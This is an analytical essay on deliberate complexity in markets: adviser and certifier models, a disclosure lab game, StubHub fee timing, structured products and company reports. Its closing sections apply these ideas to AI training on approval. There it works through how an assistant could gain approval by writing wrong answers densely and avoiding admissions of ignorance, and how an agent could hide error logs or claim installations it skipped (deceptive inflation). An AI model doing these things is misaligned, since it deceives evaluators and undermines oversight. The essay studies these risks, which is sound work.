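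The level depends on how closely his interests align with hers. Asriyan and colleagues measure this alignment by how much a good account pays him compared with a bad one. The table again uses their curves and a bar of 0.5. The last column shows the customer's average gain per recommendation if a good account saves her $100 and a bad one costs her $100.

| Pay for a good account, relative to a bad one | Accounts that are good | Accounts that the adviser complicates | Customer's average gain |
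|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 30% | 0% | $10 |
| 30% | 56% | 44% | $32 |
| 75% | 80% | 100% | $63 |

When the adviser's interests are closer to the customer's, the accounts are better but harder to understand. He has more reason to offer good accounts, so she trusts him more, and because of that trust he gains by complicating them. Ranking these three markets by how clear their paperwork is would therefore put the one with the worst accounts first.

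She does well in the best-aligned market because of the alignment, but the complexity still costs her money. If no adviser there could add complexity, bad accounts would be less likely to get through, so advisers would offer fewer of them. The share of good accounts would rise from 80% to 86%, and her average gain from $63 to $74.

Quality can also dip temporarily as alignment improves. With these curves, this happens when a good account pays about half as much as a bad one. Until that point, advisers with good accounts keep them simple, so customers treat complexity as a bad sign. Then these advisers start complicating their accounts too, and customers can no longer use complexity to spot bad ones. Bad accounts become easier to sell, and the share of good accounts drops from about 70% to 63% before rising again.

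Asriyan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, which found that American brokers with a legal duty to act in their clients' interest offered better products. The model by Asriyan and colleagues predicts that such a duty could also make the products more complex, but they say this prediction is untested.

### Adding honest advisers

Alignment can also improve because some advisers are honest. Suppose a share q of advisers earn more from good accounts than from bad ones, and customers can't tell which advisers these are. These honest advisers always offer good accounts, but they don't affect the market if q is small.

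In the middle row of the table, 56% of accounts are good. If half of all advisers become honest, the others respond by offering good accounts only 12% of the time, and the total stays at 56%. The honest advisers raise the reputation of the whole profession, and the others exploit it until it falls back to where it was. Once more than 56% of advisers are honest, the others are already offering only bad accounts, so each additional honest adviser raises average quality.

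Accounts get more complex as the share of honest advisers rises. If 80% of advisers are honest, they all complicate their good accounts, even though they have nothing to hide. An honest adviser still loses when a customer misreads a good account and turns it down.

### When refusing is costly

The approval bar falls if the customer has more to gain from a good account or if her current account is worse. If a good account would save her $300 instead of $100, and a bad one would still cost her $100, the bar drops from 0.5 to 0.25. In the market where 56% of accounts were good, the share of good accounts falls to 30%, and advisers complicate 70% of accounts instead of 44%.

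Advisers still simplify good accounts and complicate bad ones, and each kind is as likely to get a yes as before, but a larger share of the accounts are now bad. If that share had stayed the same, a customer with a lower bar would accept more bad accounts. Advisers therefore offer more of them, until she is as hard to persuade as she was at the start.

Complexity increases both when interests align and when customers become more eager, but quality rises in the first case and falls in the second. An increase in complexity therefore doesn't show whether a market is getting better or worse unless we know what caused it. Asriyan and colleagues apply the idea to laws that a country passes in a hurry. If leaving things as they are is very harmful, voters will accept a reform they would otherwise have questioned, so politicians can offer worse and more complicated ones. Competition between advisers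 has the opposite effect in this model, because a customer who can find another adviser loses less by refusing.

### If simplifying allowed a perfect check

All of these results depend on the customer sometimes misreading even a simple description. Obfuscation disappears in a benchmark that Asriyan and colleagues also consider, where she learns the truth for certain if and only if the adviser simplifies.

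1. An adviser with a good account can always simplify, prove that it is good and get a yes. He will never settle for less than that.
2. Suppose that he complicated instead and still got a certain yes. The customer would have to be accepting complicated accounts whatever her impression of them, so an adviser with a bad account could complicate too and get the same yes.
3. Every adviser would then offer bad accounts, because they pay more. The customer would know this and refuse, so there cannot have been a certain yes to begin with.
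4. Good accounts must therefore be simple. A complicated account must be bad, and the customer refuses it, so nobody offers one.

This is the unravelling argument with complexity in place of silence. It fails in the main model because a simple description of a good account no longer guarantees a yes. As long as some risk of misreading remains, advisers offer some bad accounts. With a perfect check they offer none, even though they would still prefer to sell bad accounts and could still complicate them.

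### Complicating a certifier's task

Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, reach similar conclusions about certifiers, such as a rating agency that grades a bank's financial products or a referee who reviews an academic paper. Their certifier decides how thoroughly to understand a report, and each further step of understanding takes more effort when the report is more complex. She then approves or rejects the product, and is worse off if she approves a bad one or rejects a good one.

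The certifier can see how complex the sender has made the report, whereas the adviser's customer could not tell how much of the difficulty the adviser had created. A sender with a bad product would give himself away if he chose a different level of complexity from senders with good products. Perez-Richet and Prady assume that copying them is easy enough for him to do it. Every sender then chooses the same complexity, and the certifier learns nothing from it.

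Each product has a natural level of complexity, and departing from it takes effort. Perez-Richet and Prady use "complexity inflation" to mean that senders go above the level natural for a good product. They show that this can happen only if the certifier leans towards approval before she reads anything, because she expects to lose less from a wrong approval than from a wrong rejection. If she leans towards rejection, senders simplify.

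One of their examples can be worked out with numbers. The certifier reads the report and gets a score that averages m for good products and −m for bad ones, with a random error of standard deviation 1. The better she understands the report, the larger m is. If 80% of products are good and both mistakes are equally costly, she should approve any product that scores above −0.69/m, so she should set a lower pass mark when she understands less.

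| Certifier's understanding (m) | Pass mark | Good products that pass | Bad products that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.35 | 99% | 5% |
| 0.8 | −0.87 | 95% | 53% |
| 0.4 | −1.73 | 98% | 91% |

A sender with a good product likes the top row best, where the certifier understands him well. But if m can't exceed 0.8, he is better off confusing her further. At 0.4 she makes more mistakes, but she is lenient enough that he still benefits. In this example, a limit on m of about 0.83 is enough to guarantee complexity inflation, provided that simplifying takes effort and certification is worthwhile for both kinds of sender. If only 30% of products were good, poorer understanding would raise the pass mark instead. Cutting m from 0.8 to 0.4 would then reduce a good product's chance of passing from 61% to 25%, so its sender would want to be as clear as he could.

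The certifier is always worse off when reports are more complex. The public might conceivably benefit if it wanted her to be more lenient, but if she leans towards approval and the public wants her to be stricter, complexity harms both.

The model has many equilibria, some simple and some complex. Perez-Richet and Prady focus on those that are best for senders with good products, arguing that these senders should determine which equilibrium occurs because the others have to imitate them. This is plausible, but their result depends partly on this selection rule. Asriyan and colleagues don't need such a rule because their customer can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the adviser, which normally leaves only one equilibrium in which she ever accepts anything.

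### Which assumptions matter most

In both models, people know how well they have understood something. The trusting customer accepts a difficult account because she knows her impression of it is unreliable. But if she thinks she misreads 10% of accounts when she actually misreads 40%, she will follow her impressions. A good account then gets a yes 60% of the time instead of 90%, and a bad one 40% of the time instead of 10%.

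Those figures are the same whether her trust is 0.8 or 0.3. Overconfidence removes both the jump to 100% and the drop to zero, so complicating always hurts good accounts and always helps bad ones. Perez-Richet and Prady find a similar result when the certifier leans towards approval but can't observe complexity. Senders with bad products still complicate, but those with good products simplify, even under the limit on understanding that would otherwise guarantee complexity inflation. The result that honest people complicate too therefore depends on an audience that knows when it hasn't understood. The result that people with something to hide complicate is more robust, and they have a reason to do so even when an overconfident customer distrusts them.

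Justified trust is also a strong assumption, because a reputation can outlast the behaviour that earned it. Suppose a good account pays the adviser 30% as much as a bad one, but customers still have a trust of 0.8 from better times. He then does best by offering only bad accounts and complicating them all, and 72% of customers will say yes. Asriyan and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when trust in financial advisers was high and possibly undeserved. Their model excludes this case, so its reassuring result, that complexity and quality rise together as interests align, holds only if customers' trust matches advisers' current behaviour.

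The model's assumption that bad accounts pay the adviser more explains why anyone offers one, but it doesn't affect whether he simplifies or complicates his description. Once he has an account to sell, his payment for selling it is fixed, so he picks whichever description is more likely to get a yes. An adviser who earned the same from good and bad accounts would make the same choice at the same level of trust. This part of the model is closest to training on approval, where a thumbs-up can count the same whether or not the answer was right.

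The customer also can only accept or refuse the account. She can't ask for a clearer description or penalize the adviser for wasting her time. If she could, an adviser with a good account could easily reduce the risk of a misreading, and one with a bad account would have to explain why he couldn't do the same.

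## What do experiments and market data show about deliberate complexity?

In the models, whether obfuscation benefits a seller depends on how people react to something hard to understand. They may become suspicious, give the seller the benefit of the doubt, or trust their own unreliable reading. Market data can't easily show which, because a bank's fee document may be forty pages long for good reasons. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022) avoided this problem with a laboratory game in which the truth is always a single number, so any complexity in a report of it is unnecessary.

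### One number in twenty pieces

In each round, a computer draws a secret number from 1 to 10 and shows it to one player, the sender. She has to report it truthfully to another player, the receiver, but she chooses whether he sees the number itself or a string of up to 20 numbers that add up to it. If the secret number is 3 and she chooses a length of six, the computer might show him 7, −9, 4, 10, −2 and −7. The receiver has 60 seconds to guess the secret number. He earns more the closer his guess is, and she earns more the higher it is. Both players know this.

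Jin and colleagues had 294 people play 30 rounds each, switching roles at random, and the senders behaved quite differently from what the unravelling argument predicts. Under that argument, a sender with a 10 would report it simply, then so would a sender with a 9, and so on down to 2, so receivers would take any long report for a 1.

| Secret number | Short reports (1 to 5 numbers) | Long reports (15 to 20 numbers) | Average guess, all reports |
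|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 73% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 34% | 39% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 58% | 20% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 80% | 9% | 9.6 |

Senders used short reports 43% of the time. Those with low numbers mostly hid them in longer reports, while those with high numbers mostly did not. Senders with a 5 were split.

Receivers were fairly good at the sums, and the median guess was right for every secret number. But when they got a low number wrong, they usually guessed too high. This was partly because nobody could guess below 1, and partly because the computer entered a random guess for anyone who ran out of time, which happened with about 10% of the 20-number reports. Excluding these random guesses, guesses on 20-number reports were still 0.48 too high on average.

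The middle numbers are more informative because receivers could guess too high or too low. When the number behind a long report was 4, 5 or 6, the average guess was about 0.1 too high. In a 2018 draft, Jin and colleagues calculated that receivers who understood the senders' behaviour, and knew how often they made addition errors themselves, would have guessed about 0.18 too low. The difference is small, but it means that receivers weren't suspicious enough of long reports.

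Senders with low numbers therefore benefited from complicating their reports. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if receivers had always known the number. For numbers of 7 and above, receivers' guesses from long reports were about 0.9 too low, so senders with high numbers had good reason to be brief. An overconfident audience would be expected to produce this pattern, in which complexity helps bad accounts and hurts good ones. The game doesn't test the prediction by Asriyan and colleagues that trusted advisers complicate good accounts too, because receivers estimate a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

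Some senders passed up the profit. In about 16% of the rounds when they had a 1, 2 or 3, they reported it in five numbers or fewer, and that share didn't change between the first and second half of the game. Jin and colleagues suspect that some people thought this was the right thing to do. As receivers, the same people were somewhat more likely to guess one too high after a simple report, perhaps to reward the sender.

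### Suspicious readers who still guess too high

After every round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own payoff. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, where senders could withhold the number but not complicate the report, such feedback brought play close to full disclosure. Here, people mostly learned from it how to obfuscate better. Senders whose number was 1 raised their average report length from 14.5 in the first ten rounds to 16.0 in the last ten, while those whose number was 10 cut theirs from 5.8 to 2.5. Receivers made smaller mistakes over time, but they were still guessing too high at a similar rate in the last ten rounds. Some groups played without feedback, and their mistakes on long reports were not significantly different.

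The receivers had worked out that long reports tended to mean low secret numbers. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked everybody for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5 and the truth was 3.6, so people were too cynical. Yet their guesses about such reports during the game had averaged 4.2.

Overconfidence could explain this. Of the long reports, 56% hid a 1, 2 or 3, and only 5% hid a 7. So a receiver who adds up a long report and gets 7 has some reason to think he made a mistake. In a paid test after the game, people got about 72% of such sums right when they finished in time. If their errors were spread evenly over the other nine answers, the receiver's confidence in his 7 should depend on his beliefs as follows.

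- **If he knows both how senders behave and how often he errs,** he should be about 56% sure.
- **If he is naive about senders,** and thinks that a long report is as likely to hide a 7 as any other number, he will be about 72% sure.
- **If he thinks that he never makes mistakes,** he will be completely sure, however cynical he is about senders.

Of the 160 people who took the test, 34% got all four sums right, but 42% believed they had. Feedback might not correct this overconfidence. Jin and colleagues note that other experiments have found that people learn more readily from good news about their abilities than from bad news. A receiver who learns that the 7 was really a 2 can blame a careless mistake.

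Jin and colleagues changed their view of how much naivety and overconfidence each contributed to receivers' mistakes. In their 2018 drafts, they attributed the mistakes to overconfidence and held that receivers were not naive. In a February 2021 revision, they classed 12.6% of participants as naive and 33.8% as overconfident, and found that more naive or more overconfident participants guessed further above the truth. They calculated that this amount of naivety could not by itself explain the high guesses for middle numbers, but that it could when combined with the overconfidence measured in the test. In the published abstract, they say only that the mistakes "could be driven by" one or the other.

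The data can't separate naivety from overconfidence very well. In the October 2018 simulations, entirely naive receivers matched the real guesses about as closely as moderately overconfident ones did. The evidence against widespread naivety comes from people's stated beliefs, which Jin and colleagues collected at the end, without payment. The distinction matters because a warning that complicated reports usually hide bad news might help naive readers, but overconfident readers already know this.

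People have made similar mistakes with their own money when choosing health insurance. Jin and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor of 23,894 employees at an American firm, who chose among health plans that differed only in premiums and cost sharing. Most picked a plan that was worse than another available plan whatever happened to their health, and the extra spending came to 24% of the premiums. Comparing the plans takes harder arithmetic than adding up twenty numbers, as players did in the game. Overconfidence tends to grow with the difficulty of a task, so the game may understate the effect of complexity.

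### Memory chips on a price search engine

In the game, a receiver meets one sender at a time and can't go elsewhere. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied a market where switching sellers was about as easy as possible. The website Pricewatch listed computer parts from dozens of small shops, cheapest first. Ellison and Ellison recorded its memory chip prices hourly for a year from May 2000, and matched them with sales and cost records from a firm that ran two of the shops.

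Shops found many ways to make comparison harder. When Pricewatch ranked them by item price alone, some listed a chip for $1 and charged $40 for shipping. Pricewatch capped the basic shipping fee at $11, and one shop then announced that orders shipped at the basic fee might take two weeks to arrive. Other shops sold the cheapest chips with no warranty and a 20% charge for returns, or honoured the listed price only for orders placed by telephone. In a few cases, Ellison and Ellison could not find the listed price on the shop's own site.

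The most common tactic was to advertise a low-quality chip at a low price, then persuade visitors to buy a better one. Better chips cost little more to supply, sometimes only a dollar or two wholesale. The firm that provided the data occasionally sent them to customers who had ordered the low-quality chip, without telling them, to avoid returns.

Ellison and Ellison estimate price elasticities between −17 and −33 for the cheapest chips, meaning that a 1% price increase would cut a shop's sales by roughly 17% to 33%. Under a textbook rule, a firm's most profitable margin, as a share of its price, is 1 divided by the size of the elasticity, which here gives 3% to 6%. The firm's actual average markup on memory chips was about 12%.

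Part of the explanation is that customers compared little besides the advertised chips. A shop that slipped from first to seventh on the Pricewatch list sold 83% fewer cheap chips, but also 66% fewer medium-quality chips and 51% fewer high-quality ones, although the list didn't show prices for either. The firm's two websites sold identical products. Among people who bought a better chip from one of the two, the cheap chip's position on the list affected which site they used about as much as the price of the chip they bought. Someone who had compared all the prices would have ignored the cheap chip's position.

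Selling upgrades can also support high margins without confusing anybody. When one site was first on a list for larger memory chips, 63% of its sales were the cheap kind, compared with 35% when it was tenth. The lowest price attracts bargain hunters, who rarely upgrade, so shops gain less from cutting prices than the elasticity suggests. This would hold even if every customer correctly foresaw every price. Ellison and Ellison find evidence for both explanations, so incomplete comparison can account for only part of the gap between 12% and the textbook margin. The figures also come from a single firm.

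Still, these customers knew enough about computers to install their own memory, and they were using a tool built for comparing prices. The shops responded to the tool by adding obstacles, as Ellison and Wolitzky's model would later predict.

### Ticket fees that appear at the checkout

StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports, charges buyers a fee of about 15%. Until August 2015, its listings included the fee. It then ran an experiment on several million American visitors. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) analyses that experiment. Half the visitors saw full prices from the start, and the other half saw prices without the fee until they reached the checkout. Both groups were offered the same tickets from the same sellers at the same final prices, so the product could not explain a difference in what they bought.

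Visitors who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy something during the ten days Blake and colleagues measured, and StubHub's revenue from them was almost 21% higher. Those who bought also spent 5.4% more on average and were more likely to choose rows near the stage. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive seat, so hiding it makes good seats look like better value than they are.

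The fee did surprise people. Among visitors who reached the order review, 33% of those who had seen full prices went on to buy, compared with 19% of those who had just discovered the fee. Many in the second group went back to look at other tickets, some of them several times. But showing the fee late drew so many more people towards the checkout that StubHub still earned more.

Experience with the site helped customers only a little. Showing fees late raised revenue by about 22% among visitors with no recorded history on the site, and by 15% among those who had visited at least ten times. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because frequent visitors differ from others in many ways, but people who had visited ten times had very likely seen the fee before. Buyers who had seen the fee late were also about 3% less likely to abandon StubHub over the following year, so a manager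 who watched only sales and customer loyalty would have seen no sign of a problem. These buyers may have stayed because making any successful purchase taught them that the site was reliable.

StubHub had run the reverse experiment in 2012. It normally revealed fees late, but for 33 of 99 soccer matches it showed full prices from the start. Purchases for those matches were about 12% lower, close to the later result but, with so few matches, not quite statistically significant. Late fees don't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues describe a 2019 study of a German cinema chain that revealed its surcharge for 3D films at the checkout. More customers started to buy, but more of them gave up when they saw the surcharge, and the two effects cancelled out. A ticket buyer who has spent twenty minutes comparing seats may be more reluctant to start again than someone who just wants to see one film,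 but neither study tests this explanation.

After the 2015 experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. It could make this choice by comparing the revenue from two page designs, without a theory about naive buyers. A developer who tries two styles of answer on users and keeps the one that gets more thumbs-up is choosing in the same way.

### Investments that are complicated in themselves

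Besides hiding fees, a seller can make the product itself more complicated. Célérier and Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, studied structured products, which are investments whose return depends on a formula. For example, a product might pay 8% a year as long as a share index stays above a certain level, but pass the loss on to the investor if the index falls below it. Banks advertise the best-case return, called the headline rate.

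Célérier and Vallée used text analysis to measure the complexity of the formulas for 55,000 such products sold to European households between 2002 and 2010. Products with more complex formulas had higher headline rates and were riskier. In a 2015 draft, they add that complex products more often exposed investors to losing their entire investment. Complex products and those with high headline rates earned the banks more and performed worse afterwards. Banks were more likely to issue them when interest rates were low and ordinary savings accounts looked least attractive.

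This pattern is consistent with banks using complexity to distract people from risk, but it could also arise without that aim, because every condition under which the investor gets less helps pay for a higher headline rate and also makes the formula longer. A bank that wants to advertise 8% when safe investments pay 2% has to add conditions somewhere, even if it would be happy for customers to understand them. Célérier and Vallée describe the complexity as a by-product of catering to investors who want high yields. Such a product is hard to describe largely because of its design. No rewording would make it as simple as a savings account, so if the bank obfuscated, it did so when it designed the product.

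### Bad news, or a complicated business?

Researchers have the same difficulty with company reports, where they have looked hardest for a solution. They usually use the Fog index to measure how hard a report is to read. The index rises with sentence length and the share of long words. Li (2008) found that companies with poor earnings published annual reports that were harder to read. Their managers may have been burying bad news, but a company that has lost money may also have closed factories, written off investments or renegotiated its debts, all of which take explaining. The Fog index gives a long sentence about a debt restructuring the same score whether or not the manager wanted investors to understand it.

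In 2018, Bushee, Gow and Taylor proposed a way to separate language that is complex because the business is complex from language that obscures. When a company announces its results, its managers take questions from financial analysts on a conference call. The analysts are discussing the same business but have little reason to be obscure about it, so if their language is complicated too, the business probably is. Complexity found only in the managers' language is more likely to be obfuscation. Using this method, Bushee and colleagues found evidence that some complex language informs investors and some obscures information.

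*Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) explains how a single motive could produce both kinds. In its model, a manager wants a high share price, and only some investors, the experts, can understand technical detail. She can write a simple report, a complex one that gives experts more information, or a complex one padded with irrelevant detail. Other investors can't tell the two complex reports apart. If enough investors are experts, she chooses as follows.

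- **With very good news,** she gives the technical detail, because she wants experts to see exactly how good it is.
- **With middling news,** she writes simply.
- **With very bad news,** she pads the report, so that investors react to it as little as possible.

Complexity should then be highest when news is very good or very bad. If few investors are experts, a manager with good news does better by writing simply, so only bad news goes with complexity, as in Li's results. Padding also leads some managers with good news to leave out useful detail, because outsiders may mistake it for padding. Investors as a whole therefore learn less than they would if nobody could pad.

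To test this, Aghamolla and Smith examined 203,749 quarterly reports by American companies from 1994 to 2019. They measured how good each company's news was by the change in its share price over the three days around its earnings announcement. Reports were hardest to read when the news was very good or very bad, and the pattern was stronger in companies with more professional investors. Earlier studies generally fitted a straight line to such data, which would show complexity falling as news improves but miss the rise for very good news.

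The effect is tiny, however. A company whose shares fell 20% published a report that scored an estimated 0.12 points higher on the Fog index than one whose shares didn't move, when the typical score was around 19.6. Adding a third of a word to the average sentence would raise the score by the same amount. Such a small difference is unlikely to have fooled many investors. The real effect may be larger, since the Fog index is a crude measure and a manager could hide a great deal in short words, but these data can't show that.

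Aghamolla and Smith also checked whether unusual business events could explain the pattern by controlling for the analysts' language in 62,435 of the reports, and the pattern remained. But each extra Fog point in the analysts' language was associated with only 0.04 extra points in the company's report. The analysts' language is therefore a weak guide to how complicated a report needs to be, and controlling for it can't have removed much of the intrinsic complexity. Analysts may also pick up vocabulary from the managers they question, in which case the method would count some obfuscation as intrinsic complexity.

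The laboratory game and the StubHub experiment are much more convincing on this point, because both changed the presentation while keeping the content the same. Senders could have reported every secret number as a single number, and StubHub could have shown the full price of every ticket. Unlike Pew's comparison of account summaries, the game and the StubHub data also show who profited. Readers' mistakes are weaker evidence by themselves, even if they favour the seller. When the secret number in the game was 1, for example, any wrong guess had to be too high because receivers could not guess a lower number.

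An assistant's answers are easier to study than company reports, because researchers can't repeat a company's year with a disinterested manager writing the report. With an assistant, they can give one group of readers the original answer and another group a plainer rewrite. To test whether training on approval causes any needless difficulty, they can train copies of the same model with more or less weight on approval and compare how needlessly difficult each copy's answers are on the same questions.

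## When would training on approval reward answers that are hard to check?

A bank profits from confusing fees because its customers pay more. An assistant in training can gain only approvals, so training will make needlessly difficult answers more common only if they win more approvals than they lose. Difficulty wins approvals when evaluators miss a mistake they would have caught in a plainer answer, and loses them when evaluators misunderstand a correct answer or find the reading annoying.

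### Counting approvals

A simple formula combines these effects. It is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

expected approval = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m − k

- q is the share of answers that are correct.
- f is the rate at which evaluators reject correct answers.
- m is the rate at which they approve wrong answers.
- k is the approval lost because an answer is tiresome to read.

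Suppose an assistant can present the same content in a plain or a dense style. Evaluators reject 5% of correct answers in the plain style and 10% in the dense style, which confuses them more often. They approve 30% of wrong answers in the plain style and 60% in the dense style. The dense style also lowers approval by 5 percentage points, whether or not the answer is right, because some people dislike it. If an answer is correct with probability q, expected approval is 0.30 + 0.65q for the plain style and 0.55 + 0.30q for the dense style.

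| Share of answers that are correct (q) | Approval, plain style | Approval, dense style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 75.5% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 88.5% | 82% |

The styles tie when q is 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. Below that, there are enough wrong answers for density to pay. In general, the dividing line is

(increase in m − increase in k) / (increase in m + increase in f).

The line depends heavily on m and k, which only studies of real evaluators can supply. If the approval penalty for density were 10 points instead of 5, training would reward density only when q was below 0.57, and if the penalty were 30 points, it never would. If density raised the approval of wrong answers to 45% instead of 60%, the line would fall to 0.50. In the earlier example of the two bank accounts, where burying the mistake raised approval from 20% to 70%, the line would be 0.82 with the same f and k.

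The formula assumes that evaluators act on their impression of each answer. It leaves out the trust thresholds in the model by Asriyan and colleagues, in which a trusting customer accepts everything once difficulty is high enough and a distrustful one refuses everything.

### How often leading models are right

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark to test factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The firm also uses it to measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It calls this measure the hallucination rate and calculates it by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

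In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The closest measure to q is the share of correct answers among those a model gave. A guessing rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong, because the rate excludes questions the model answered correctly.

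| Model | Correct, out of all questions | Guessing rate | Correct, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 96% |

We can calculate the last column from the other two if we leave out partial answers. The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from its guessing rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones).

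On hard questions, a leading model can still be wrong in about a fifth of the answers it gives. These questions are harder than most of what people ask, since Artificial Analysis removed those that models had begun to answer too easily. They also have answers that somebody can look up. Open-ended answers can fail in ways that are harder to count, such as by omitting something, as the assistant did with the $70 in overdraft charges. On a question-answering test in Artificial Analysis's coding index, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor because it was more likely to omit key facts.

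All three models in the table are above 0.71, so with the invented numbers, each would lose approvals if it wrote everything densely. But an assistant can vary its style by topic, so the averages can hide topics where dense answers would win more approvals. If it gets 95% of geography questions right and 50% of tax questions, training on approval would favour plain answers about geography and dense ones about tax.

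### When the model can tell that it is wrong

A model that could identify which of its answers were wrong would gain even more approval by writing only those answers densely. With the same numbers, dense writing raises approval of a wrong answer from 30% to 55%, but lowers approval of a correct one from 95% to 85%. Most senders in the laboratory game by Jin and colleagues followed this pattern, reporting high numbers simply and hiding low ones in long sums.

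Writing only the wrong answers densely raises approval however good the model is, as long as it is sometimes wrong. When 90% of answers are correct, this strategy gets 91% approval, compared with 88.5% for writing every answer plainly and 82% for writing every answer densely.

The model doesn't need to be certain that an answer is wrong. If it can accurately estimate how likely each answer is to be right, writing densely increases expected approval whenever that probability is below 71%. Even rough estimates can be enough. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and the model classifies 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones accurately. It will label 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 correct ones as wrong. Writing all 32 densely gains 4 approvals on the wrong answers and loses 1.6 on the correct ones.

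A model that suspects it is wrong can also admit that it doesn't know. Suppose evaluators approve half of such admissions. A plain guess earns more approval than an admission only if the model is at least 31% sure of it. A dense guess always earns more than an admission, because evaluators approve 55% of dense answers even when they are wrong. In this example, a model that can write densely has no incentive to admit ignorance.

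The guessing rates fit this explanation only loosely. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 have broadly similar accuracy, but one guesses on 11% of the questions it can't answer and the other on 50%, so how often a model guesses depends on more than how much it knows. Training on approval could be one cause, but so could many other differences between Google's and Anthropic's models. The rates also don't measure whether the wrong answers were harder to check than the right ones.

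### When evaluators see only part of the work

Assistants now do much of their work out of the user's sight, for example by searching the web or running commands. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people give feedback on work they can only partly observe.

In their model, the evaluator sees a record of the work, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what could have produced it. She scores the record by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited data, standard RLHF favours whatever behaviour maximizes this apparent value, which can differ from the true value:

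apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The formula for approvals has the same structure. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, average overestimation is (1 − q)m, because evaluators approve some wrong answers, and average underestimation is qf, because they reject some correct ones. When half the answers are correct, the dense style raises overestimation from 0.15 to 0.30 but underestimation only from 0.025 to 0.05.

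Suppose the behaviour that looks best to evaluators differs from the behaviour that is truly best. It has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so evaluators must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues use this argument to prove that training must then produce at least one of two failures. In "deceptive inflation", the assistant raises its apparent value while people overestimate it more. In "overjustification", it reduces how much people underestimate it, but at the expense of its true value.

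In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. It can skip the installation, attempt it with error messages showing, or attempt it with error messages hidden. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not error messages are hidden. If the log is empty, an evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or tried and failed with error messages hidden.

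Suppose skipping the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because nobody knows to fix it. If the evaluator thinks silence is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or a skipped installation, she scores it at −3. She scores a visible failure at −5, so the agent gets a higher score by hiding errors. This is no longer true once she is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure. In simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their theory predicted.

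An evaluator's suspicion can cause a different problem. In one simulation, the installation succeeded only 10% of the time, so the agent should have skipped it. But the evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant a hidden failure, so an honest decision to skip would have looked worse than a visible failure. The agent therefore attempted the installation and left the errors showing.

In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a software library whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can turn on a detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. When the evaluator is 10% sure that no output means success, the agent produces the log to prove it did the work. When she is 90% sure, it learns to skip the installation and take credit for a success.

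Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant could similarly pad its answers with justification. Suppose evaluators wrongly reject 20% of its short correct answers, but only 5% when it adds a long justification, which carries a penalty of 5 points of approval. If the justification doesn't affect how they judge wrong answers, adding it raises net approval whenever more than a third of answers are correct. So approval can favour long answers even from a very accurate model. These answers are tiresome, but they aren't necessarily obfuscated, because the extra text may make them easier to check.

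The theorem supports the worry about dense answers but doesn't quite prove it. Lang and colleagues study missing information, such as an error message hidden from a log, which a reader can't find however carefully they look. The bank customer can see her whole answer but lacks the time or knowledge to judge it. We could treat whatever she takes in before clicking as her record of the answer, but the theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record, and two people can take in different things from the same text. The theorem also doesn't predict how large either failure will be. The simulations use tiny sets of actions and artificial evaluators, so they confirm the mathematics but are weak evidence about real assistants.

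Both failures also depend on evaluators being wrong about the agent. If evaluators reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, apparent and true value would be the same. Buyers in Ellison and Wolitzky's model at least know how much delay to expect on average, but people who rate answers may still expect the model to behave as an earlier version did.

### What carries over from markets

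An assistant trained on approval resembles the financial adviser who needs a yes, because in both cases the person deciding has to do the checking and usually can't tell how much of the difficulty was necessary. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, a firm that makes comparison harder can charge more, even if its product is perfect. But an assistant has no price to raise and can get at most one approval per answer. In the formula, it gains from density only by getting wrong answers approved. If every answer were correct, density would only reduce approvals. So more capable models should have less to gain from density on any given question, though people will probably also ask them harder ones.

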